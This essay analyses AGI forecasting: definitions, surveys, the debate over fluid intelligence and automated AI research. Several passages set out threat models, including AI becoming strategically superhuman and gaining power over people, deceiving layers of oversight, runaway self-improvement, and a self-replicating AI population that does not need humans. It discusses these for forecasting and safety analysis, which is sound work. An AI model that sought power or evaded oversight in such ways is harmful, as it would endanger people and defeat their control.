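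The evidence for acceleration doesn't settle this either. METR's conclusion concerns "well specified tasks", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. Outsiders cannot weigh these possibilities well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

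A score on a capabilities index can rise because AI systems learn more efficiently or because they have practised more skills, and the score doesn't show which. The November forecasts may therefore be right about the date of a SAR without showing whether AI systems will have fluid intelligence by then.

### Two definitions put to one group

The best way to isolate the effect of a definition is to ask similar people about two definitions at the same time, as the AI Impacts survey did. An occupation consists of tasks, so an AI that can do every task can do every occupation, and the forecast date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of AI being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The 10 per cent dates were also in the wrong order, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

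The occupation version is not logically stricter, so this gap can't measure the extra time needed to meet a stricter requirement. The researchers probably imagined different things when they read the two versions. "Task" may suggest a short, well-defined piece of work, while "occupation" may suggest a whole job with its responsibilities, exceptions and difficult customers. Some may have thought that a whole job requires more adaptation to unfamiliar situations. If so, their beliefs about fluid intelligence contributed to the gap, but neither question mentioned learning or novelty, so the answers don't show how many thought this way.

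The result also limits what we can learn from comparing forecasters. The forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts (2050) and the AI Futures Project (2027) are about 23 years apart, but a change in wording produced a gap three times as large within a single survey.

The two Metaculus dates are only about four years apart and come in a more sensible order. But the question that limits practice has the earlier date. The "first general" question has no such limit, but it requires a robot that can assemble a model car and sets harder tests of conversation, knowledge and programming. The robotics requirement alone could explain the four-year gap. The dates also don't show that efficient learning will come before general AI, since each question resolves only when a system meets all of its conditions.

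The weakly general question's 100-hour limit counts practice on *Montezuma's Revenge* but not what the system already knew, and a language model has probably read guides to this 1984 game. The limit of ten SAT exams does restrict prior knowledge, but models trained on large parts of the web have almost certainly seen more than ten. The question could therefore stay open for years because nobody trains a suitable model, even if existing models could easily do the mathematics.

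Legg's forecasts come closer to separating ordinary ability from originality, because full AGI requires achievements such as new scientific theories and minimal AGI does not. Minimal AGI may still require fluid intelligence, since ordinary people also solve unfamiliar problems. If so, the three to six years he puts between the two would be for reaching exceptional ability and the expertise that great scientists and composers need, rather than for acquiring the ability to originate ideas.

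A survey could isolate the effect of requiring fluid intelligence by using two questions that differ in a single sentence. One might ask when AI will be able to do 90 per cent of paid office work. The other would add that the system must also learn games it has never seen with no more practice than a typical person needs. Researchers would assign each question to a random half of the same panel. If the two halves gave similar dates, that would suggest the panel expects AI to have the extra ability by then anyway. Given the AI Impacts result, the researchers should repeat the experiment with several wordings before drawing conclusions from a gap between the dates.

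### A forecast that relied on puzzle scores

One forecast does rest partly on the concept of fluid intelligence. In spring 2025, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that on 1 January 2030 AGI would neither exist nor be imminent. The post's first reason was that AI models did badly on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, which people find easy. In the comments, the writer listed several models that had scored zero on ARC-AGI-2 and argued that they lacked the "fluid intelligence" to solve puzzles that nearly anyone can solve.

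Other contributors questioned this reasoning. One said that test designers choose puzzles that current models fail, so low scores soon after release reveal little. Another corrected two of the scores listed as zero, to 1.5 and 0.8 per cent, and suggested that scores might rise suddenly within one or two generations of models. That prediction has held up well, as OpenAI reported a score of 95 per cent for GPT-6 Astra about 18 months after the release of ARC-AGI-2.

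The writer had also said that a failure to reach high scores over the next several years would indicate slow progress towards AGI, and that a high score would indicate some progress, but that even 100 per cent would not show that a system was AGI. By this standard, the current scores count against the forecast but do not refute it. Suppose someone had given AGI by 2030 a 5 per cent chance, and thought that a rapid rise in scores was three times as likely if AGI was coming by then as if it was not. The rise should increase their estimate to about 14 per cent, or less if they attributed much of the improvement to practice on similar puzzles.

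The post also gave reasons that don't depend on ARC-AGI, including weak effects on productivity and slow progress in robotics. It claimed that most AI experts and superforecasters gave dates closer to 50 or 100 years away than to 5 or 10. This was right for the superforecasters of 2022, whose median of 2081 was 56 years away. For AI researchers, whether it was right depends on which AI Impacts question one uses. The date for occupations was 91 years away, but the date for tasks was 22 years away, which is closer to 10 than to 50.

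### Claims that AGI has arrived

After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, described it as the beginning of "the AGI era". He said that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and that he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined both statements within days.

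The society, which runs a long-standing research conference on AGI, compared Astra's results with a wide range of proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to ARC-AGI-3. It found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. Astra scored well in several areas, including 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Nobody had directly tested it on some other abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence. One proposal, by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, lists ten very different tasks and treats success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality.

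OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the two statements, but said that a more capable internal model had produced it and that Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The solution therefore cannot show that Astra is AGI.

Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that it already had, because language models could do many things their developers had not directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as independent, so an early chatbot could be general but not very capable. Legg, who requires reliable performance on the whole range of ordinary cognitive tasks, called the September claims premature. Astra also fails to meet Bach's requirement that a system learn better than people from far less reading.

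Readers can challenge these verdicts because each comes with at least a rough standard. According to the AGI Society, neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, so no result for Astra could show they were wrong.

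## The argument over putting fluid intelligence into timelines

Requiring fluid intelligence changes an AGI timeline only if AI systems could bring about the forecast outcome without it. In the LessWrong thread of spring 2026, Tsvi doubts that AI systems could do what matters most without it. He is questioning a contributor he calls Eli (probably Eli Tyre), who thinks stored skill could be enough to transform the world. They also disagree about how hard it would be to give AI systems the fluid intelligence they lack. Both mostly use the term in the third definition's sense, the process that produces skills, but sometimes they mean learning efficiency.

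### The case for requiring it

The argument for the requirement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The largest effects of AI will come from discovery, especially in new fields.
2. Discovery takes fluid intelligence.
3. The present performance of AI systems is weak evidence that they have it.
4. A timeline that leaves out fluid intelligence therefore forecasts the wrong event.

Eli attributed much of this to Tsvi, who accepted part of Eli's summary but said he would have worded it differently. Eli illustrated the view with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that kept up a conversation by following simple rules. A user might have thought a slightly better version would converse like a person, although such rules could never produce real conversation. On this view, people who think today's models are one step away from automating science are making the same mistake.

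Eli disputes the first premise. He thinks there would be an emergency even if AI were far from automating science, because it could destabilise the world in other ways. A system with superhuman skill in engineering, persuasion and corporate strategy might gain power over people without making any scientific discoveries. The premise could still be true, since new science may matter more in the long run. But people preparing for danger need to know when the first dangerous system will arrive, which may be well before the most powerful one.

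The second premise has become harder to defend since the thread. Either OpenAI's model produced its 722 mathematical manuscripts by searching among known techniques, in which case some discovery doesn't take fluid intelligence, or discovery does take it and the model has some. (Both conclusions assume that a good share of the results are correct and new.) Defenders of the premise could reply that proving a conjecture is the wrong kind of discovery, and Tsvi had already suggested something similar. He considers "programming" and "doing science" poor categories, since programming includes both building a routine web application and inventing an algorithm. He wants to see AI systems produce new concepts that people use in science or industry. This narrows the premise to the invention of concepts, and its defenders would have to show that the largest effects of AI depend on that.

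Eli accepts the third premise. He thought that the then-current version of Claude had quite weak fluid intelligence and made up for it with knowledge. But he concludes that if such a system can write software and solve olympiad problems, then these tasks, and tasks in general, require less general intelligence than he had assumed. Tsvi replies that one should also conclude that tasks differ in how much general intelligence they require.

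Suppose people once thought that ten kinds of work all required fluid intelligence, and systems with little of it can now do seven. Those seven aren't a random sample, so we can't apply Laplace's rule of succession, which would give such systems an 89 per cent chance of being able to do the next one. AI systems learned the seven first because there were many examples to learn from or a program could check the answers, and the other three may lack both. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

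Whether timelines should require fluid intelligence depends on what the forecast is for. Tsvi thinks that people trying to reduce existential risk put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years, so he wants to know how likely that is. Eli tells policymakers that full or nearly full automation of AI development is likely between 2027 and 2029, with AI that can outmanoeuvre people perhaps weeks or months later. He says he would change that message if he came to think that automated research was unlikely to lead quickly to superintelligence. Both therefore need to know when AI will be able to make discoveries. An official planning for unemployment needs to know when AI will be able to do most jobs, and would be badly served by a forecast of when it will be able to do new science.

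### How far stored skill can replace it

Eli thinks that almost nothing most people do requires fluid intelligence. He says that even those who use it at work could mostly do as well or better with an enormous memory of past cases. For example, a doctor who sees a rare combination of symptoms may have to reason from physiology, while a system with millions of records may find a dozen patients with the same combination. People also use memory in place of reasoning, but a model can store far more than anyone can learn in a lifetime.

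Tsvi suspects that Eli underestimates how much general intelligence people use and overestimates how useful language models are. Neither cites a measurement, and one would be hard to make because the same work can be routine for one person and new to another.

Eli's one quantitative reason is that AI agents can already do almost all human mental work, weighted by the time people spend on it, or are a few doublings of METR's time horizon away. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that it rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in the first months of 2026. Three more doublings would take it to 96 hours, or more than two working weeks.

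Weighting work by time favours Eli's side of the argument. Suppose a scientist works 2,000 hours a year and has the decisive ideas in 20 of them. A system that could do everything else would do 99 per cent of the work by hours, yet it might never make a discovery alone. Tsvi asked Eli why METR's results imply that we are close to having the ideas needed to automate discovery. The results don't show this by themselves, because the tasks are mostly well defined and the measure gives no extra weight to the hours that matter most.

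Stored skill can also grow. Eli suggests that agents could design their own training tasks whenever they meet something unfamiliar. He compares this to AlphaZero, which learned much less from each game than a person does but could play enough games to become superhuman at Go within hours. A system facing a new field could generate 100,000 practice problems, train on them overnight and be good at that field by morning. It would learn inefficiently, but an employer might not notice.

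The method works only where a system can generate relevant practice and check its own attempts. Another participant in the thread argued that reinforcement learning gives models strong reasoning on the topics it covers, but that on other topics they rely on the much weaker general ability they acquire in pretraining. Automated research could extend the coverage to many more topics. The participant thought that if this still left too many gaps, AI that could run the whole economy might be 10 to 20 years away.

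### Eli's three routes

Eli doesn't rely on substitution alone. He claims that at least one of the following is true:

| Claim | Eli's probability |
|---|---|
| AI can become strategically superhuman (able to outcompete people in gaining power or in improving AI) without fluid intelligence | 80% |
| Ordinary development of language models will soon produce fluid intelligence, using ideas that are not very clever | 40% |
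| One or two breakthroughs are missing, and automated engineering will help people find them soon | 30% |

He gave these figures as rough guesses, and they need not add up to 100 per cent. The second and third claims exclude each other, so together they give a 70 per cent chance that AI will soon have fluid intelligence. The first claim is compatible with either, because AI might acquire fluid intelligence even if it doesn't need it to gain power. The probability that at least one of the three claims is true is therefore at least 80 per cent, or 94 per cent if the first is independent of the other two.

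The 80 per cent is also a different kind of figure, because it concerns what is possible, not when it will happen. Someone could agree with Eli that AI systems don't need fluid intelligence to gain power, yet expect them to take another 30 years to acquire enough specialised skill.

Tsvi said roughly equal figures would look strange unless the three claims had a common cause, such as a belief that current systems already have nearly everything. Eli conceded that this was fair. He said he could hardly distinguish a world where one key idea is missing from a world where only engineering remains, so he gave them similar probabilities.

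Eli expects ordinary development to work mainly because it has worked so far. Developers made the models larger and trained them on more data, then on automatically generated mathematics and programming problems, and then built software that let them act as agents. Eli, who is not an AI researcher, says he had all these ideas years before companies got them to work. He gives at least a 50 per cent chance that the present path will lead to strategically superhuman AI without any innovation bigger than *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Another participant objected that it is unclear how big an innovation the transformer was, since earlier networks already used attention.

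Tsvi thinks these simple ideas mostly extracted abilities already present in human writing. If so, their success shows that such abilities are surprisingly easy to extract, but it is little evidence about how to build a mind that could have produced the writing. He adds that progress may have been fast because developers were using up the available data.

Participants in the thread also disagreed about why models struggle with long projects. One attributed the problem to training, in which models practise on short tasks and never have to learn and adapt over several days. If that is the whole explanation, developers can solve the problem by training on longer tasks. The person who had started the discussion disputed this explanation. He thought that people who had only done varied, difficult school projects lasting about eight hours would probably manage a year-long project after struggling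 at first. The other participant, who had taught philosophy, replied that students who had only written three-paragraph essays found serious papers hard.

But both agreed that people become reasonably good at long projects after only a few examples. Models apparently learn less efficiently and need many more. So ordinary development has to either make long practice tasks cheap enough to supply in bulk or produce models that learn from fewer of them.

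### Whether finding the missing ideas takes fluid intelligence

Many forecasts of rapid progress depend on AI doing AI research. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) says the almost default story is that general superintelligence will arrive shortly after AI research is automated. This automation has begun. Clark says AI systems increasingly write the tests and check the code as well, and are good enough to automate a major component of AI research and development.

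Tsvi's main objection is that this may be the wrong component. If finding the missing ideas takes fluid intelligence, systems without it can't find them, however much engineering they do. The kind of research that AI can take over has not produced those ideas so far, so automating it would give us more of the same results faster.

Evolution is a counterexample to the extreme form of this objection. It produced human intelligence through blind variation and selection, so a blind search can in principle find whatever fluid intelligence consists of, but evolution took an enormous amount of time. The dispute is therefore about how much the search would cost AI companies and how much insight they would need to shorten it.

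Eli thinks AI research already resembles such a search. He says researchers list 20 obvious things to try and then try them. People in the field jokingly call this "grad-student descent", a play on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. AI agents would outnumber graduate students and work faster. But people still choose the list, and even a long list of obvious ideas can omit the one that works. In the two projects in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents managed the engineering but not the research, which fits Tsvi's view that engineering is the easier part.

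People could still supply the ideas while AI did the rest. How much this would help depends on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI speeds up a share *a* of the work by a factor *k*, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*]

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of which depend on human insight. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could go at most five times as fast.

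| Share of research time that AI cannot take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 20% | 5 times |
| 1% | 100 times |

Tsvi expects human judgement to remain the bottleneck and doubts that progress would more than about double in speed. The formula gives this limit if AI can take over half the work. AI alone had made Anthropic's progress an estimated 1.7 times as fast by autumn 2026. This is within his limit, but the estimate comes from an early stage and doesn't show where the speed-up will stop.

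If AI could do 99 per cent of the work, as in the example of the scientist, the same law would support Eli's argument. He says even geniuses spend most of their time on routine work, and automating it would free them for the rest. He imagines a world in which AI does most jobs but visibly lacks one thing, and whoever supplies it would be enormously rewarded. About a quarter of people with doctorates in mathematics and computer science might then work on the problem. In that world, he would expect runaway self-improvement within about two years, with a 90 per cent chance within ten and a 95 per cent chance within 35.

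Tsvi had not considered this scenario before, and said it would substantially shorten his timelines if it were likely. At first he doubted that people could be moved so easily from routine work to deep problems, and he expected strong political pressure to stop such a process. He also noted that the Industrial Revolution, computers and the internet all freed people to do other things without bringing about AGI on any particular schedule. Eli replied that many scientific discoveries were still missing then, whereas only one or two may be missing now. His reply answers the comparison only if one already agrees with him about how little is missing.

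The contributor who started the discussion takes a position between the two. He thinks systems will automate AI research without very high fluid intelligence, though by then they will have more than they do now. He expects them to match somewhat weaker human scientists at learning and adapting over a few months of relevant work. If fluid intelligence comes in degrees, a system with a moderate amount might find a way to build one with more. Tsvi's objection would then apply only if the first useful idea requires more fluid intelligence than such systems will have.

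Tsvi also doubts that the evidence justifies so much confidence. Suppose someone gives AGI an 80 per cent chance of being more than 15 years away, and five years later gives it a 50 per cent chance of arriving within ten years. Scenarios in which AGI arrives within the original 15 years started with at most 20 per cent of the probability. For them to make up half of what remains, the evidence must have ruled out scenarios that held at least 60 per cent of the original probability. Tsvi says nobody has been able to tell him what evidence did this.

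The same change looks less dramatic when expressed as odds. The odds of an early arrival rose from 1:4 to 1:1, which requires evidence only four times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. Whether the success of language models is evidence of that strength depends again on the third premise. If copying from human writing would have produced much the same success whether or not AGI is near, the evidence is much weaker. Tsvi's estimate for AGI within five or ten years has also risen, from under 2 per cent a decade ago to about 5 per cent.

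### If progress depends on training data

The post *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence?* examines what would follow if fluid intelligence improved slowly and most progress came from relevant training data. Its author assigns about a 20 per cent probability to scenarios where this seriously slows AI progress compared with, for example, the AI Futures Project's median timelines at the time.

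The post gives two reasons not to infer too much from METR's time horizon. First, longer tasks have less training data and depend more on choosing the right methods in the right order. Second, METR's tasks have fairly clear goals, and open-ended ones may be much harder. The time horizon could reach a month while companies' AI systems were only an excellent team of assistants that could not replace a senior researcher. The writer imagines that making AI research ten times as fast would take years of gruelling effort, much longer than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

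Whether this happens depends mostly on how AI affects AI research. In one case, AI makes programmers much more productive, but progress still has to wait for expensive experiments and for people with the taste to choose them. In the other, AI systems work out the principles of AI research well enough to surpass the best human experts, who have limited working memory and poor intuitions about spaces with thousands of dimensions. The writer thinks that even the slower case would eventually lead to a new design with superhuman fluid intelligence, probably quite soon, so the 20 per cent is mostly the probability of a delay.

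If the hypothesis is right, abilities should grow very unevenly. Models would improve fastest at programming, mathematics and digital games, where a computer can generate problems and check answers. They would improve more slowly in medicine and the biology of living organisms, where data comes from expensive experiments. Robotics could improve quickly or slowly, because simple physics is easy to simulate but every kind of home is not. If models instead became generally better at unfamiliar problems, they should also improve in fields with little new data. The post mentions chess as a possible example. Models became much better at it, although the number of chess games in their basic training data probably changed little after 2023.

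The writer also proposes tests, including a "trap" game that punishes normal habits, such as a version of chess in which controlling the centre of the board is a mistake. A system that only applies stored rules should keep losing, while one that learns should soon change its play. People fall for such traps too, so a fair test would compare how many games people and AI systems need to recover.

Weak fluid intelligence would also affect safety. The post argues that a system needs very good general reasoning to deceive several layers of oversight, so a period of skilled but inflexible AI would be comparatively safe. One commenter worries about how that period would end, because slow progress would give companies a strong reason to look for a different design that learns from less data. If they found one, abilities could jump, and safety methods developed for language models might not work on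 the new system. The writer shares this concern. It is a good reason to forecast when fluid intelligence will arrive, even if it makes little difference to employment.

### What the requirement does to a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 0.3 probability of having human-level fluid intelligence by 2030, as measured by some agreed test. The outcome in question, such as AI being able to do most office work by 2030, has a probability of 0.9 if AI has fluid intelligence by then and 0.4 if it doesn't. The probability of the outcome is

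0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.27 + 0.28 = 0.55

If the forecaster's definition of AGI requires both the outcome and fluid intelligence, only the first part counts, and the probability falls by the 0.28 that comes from substitution, to 0.27. If the forecaster thought the outcome impossible without fluid intelligence, the substitution part would be zero, and the probability would be 0.27 with or without the requirement.

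The first two rows of the table give these two cases. The third is a forecaster who is more optimistic about fluid intelligence but hardly believes in substitution:

| Forecaster | Fluid intelligence by 2030 | Outcome with it | Outcome without it | Outcome | Outcome and fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Chloe | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

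Ana and Chloe agree about the outcome for different reasons. If a study showed that fluid intelligence was decades away, but told them nothing else about the pace of progress, Ana's forecast for the outcome would fall to 0.4 and Chloe's to almost nothing. Ana and Ben give the same probability for AGI when it requires fluid intelligence, although Ana is twice as confident as Ben that AI will be able to do most office work.

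How much the requirement delays a forecast also depends on how soon fluid intelligence follows the forecast outcome. Eli thinks stored skill can substitute for fluid intelligence, but he would be surprised if AI did almost all work for very long before someone found the missing ideas, so the requirement would probably delay his date by only a few years. It would also make little difference to Tsvi, because he thinks AI probably needs general intelligence to do what worries him most. Neither of them combines the two views that would make the requirement matter most, which are that stored skill will soon be enough for most work and that fluid intelligence is decades away.

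The contributor who had started the discussion gave a median of about six years for the full automation of AI research and about nine for fluid intelligence at the level of top human experts. He also expects that by the time AI systems match people in general fluid intelligence, they will be far better than people in most fields, since they can train for longer and have other advantages. In his view, a timeline that waited for fluid intelligence would give a date after much of the change had already happened.

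He warns that adding the typical delay to the first median doesn't give the second. Suppose the automation of AI research is equally likely to take 2, 6 or 20 years, and the delay after it is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 12 years. The medians are 6 and 2, which add to 8. But the nine possible totals are 3, 4, 7, 8, 14, 18, 21, 22 and 32 years, so the median total is 14. The long delays raise the median total more than the short ones lower it, and a forecaster who publishes only medians leaves them out.

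### Three ways to state a timeline

In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argued in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the term "AGI" had become too vague to be worth debating. Some people said Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed, because the model still couldn't do things such as run a profitable vending machine, but she thought a clearer milestone would be more useful than winning the argument.

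She proposed a self-sufficient AI population as a milestone. This means a group of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every person died. She thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not to happen within ten. An older post on the Effective Altruism Forum had made a similar complaint about "AGI" and other common terms. It recommended choosing events that track something people care about and are easy to forecast, and perhaps also requiring them to be simple and depend only on what the AI can do.

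These suggestions give three tests for a timeline. Can people tell whether the event has happened? Does it track what matters? Does it expose disagreements that would otherwise stay hidden? A single AGI date with a fluid-intelligence requirement, a set of outcomes, and separate milestones with conditional forecasts do differently on each:

| Form of timeline | Can people tell whether it has happened? | Does it track what matters? | Does it expose disagreement? |
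|---|---|---|---|
| One AGI date that requires fluid intelligence | Only with an agreed test | Discovery, and perhaps the point at which safety methods fail | Poorly |
| Outcomes only | Usually, if one can count them | Jobs, power and other direct effects | Partly |
| Separate milestones with conditional forecasts | Yes for most milestones, but only some of the conditionals | Both | Best |

A single date that includes the requirement is easy to report, but it is the weakest option. None of the three definitions of fluid intelligence has an agreed threshold yet, so two people could look at GPT-6 Astra's results and disagree about whether it had passed. A late date could also mean either that the forecaster expects slow progress in general, or that they expect AI to do most work soon but to lack fluid intelligence. Ana and Ben differ in this way even though they share the same figure, 0.27.

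Outcomes work better because people can observe them without settling what intelligence is, but they still need careful wording. The forum post discusses "transformative AI", which some people define as AI that causes a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. If one year's AI would take ten years to cause such a change and the next year's AI would take only one, the earlier AI could cause the change, but the later one would probably do so first. It is unclear which one counts as transformative. A forecaster has to say whether a date refers to when AI becomes able to cause an outcome or when the outcome happens.

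Cotra's milestone depends on deployment as well as ability, whereas the forum post leans towards ability alone. If companies never let AI run power stations, her milestone won't arrive, however capable the models are. She considers this dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects companies in the chip industry to automate as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future. The dependence is a drawback for anyone who only wants to know what models can do.

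Cotra's milestone doesn't mention fluid intelligence, but an AI population that lasted for centuries would have to find new materials, adapt to a changing environment and invent technology beyond anything people have. Doing that by reciting what people already know would be very hard. If stored skill and large-scale search could do it anyway, adding a fluid-intelligence requirement would only hide a very important event. Telling exactly when AI has reached the milestone would be harder, because nobody can remove all the people to test it. Cotra expects an ambiguous period when a few people still do scattered jobs and no one knows whether they are essential.

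Forecasters can still agree on outcomes for different reasons, as Ana and Chloe do, and separate milestones make the difference visible. A forecaster could give one date for the automation of AI research, another for most office work and a third for a fixed test of learning efficiency on unpublished problems. They would also give the probability of each outcome by a given year, both if AI systems succeed on that test and if they don't. Eli and Tsvi spent much of their exchange trying to work out what the other believed, and a few such numbers at the start would have saved them some of that effort.

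This works only if the wording is concrete. In another LessWrong discussion, a sceptic said that "competent agentic behavior" from AI would raise their confidence in short timelines to at least 75 per cent. A second contributor asked them to define the phrase so that irrelevant weaknesses, such as poor eyesight in video games, wouldn't decide the matter. The suggested replacement was a system that often completes messy software tasks that would take a skilled person a week, and that checks with whoever set the task when something is ambiguous. People who disagree about whether such a system would show general intelligence could still agree on whether it exists.

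A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. If AI passes the fluid-intelligence test by 2030, nobody can check Ana's estimate of 0.4 for the case where it doesn't. Forecasters can reduce this problem by asking about several years and several outcomes. For example, if AI hasn't passed the test by the end of 2027, forecasts of what it could do by then without fluid intelligence can be scored, even if it passes a year later.
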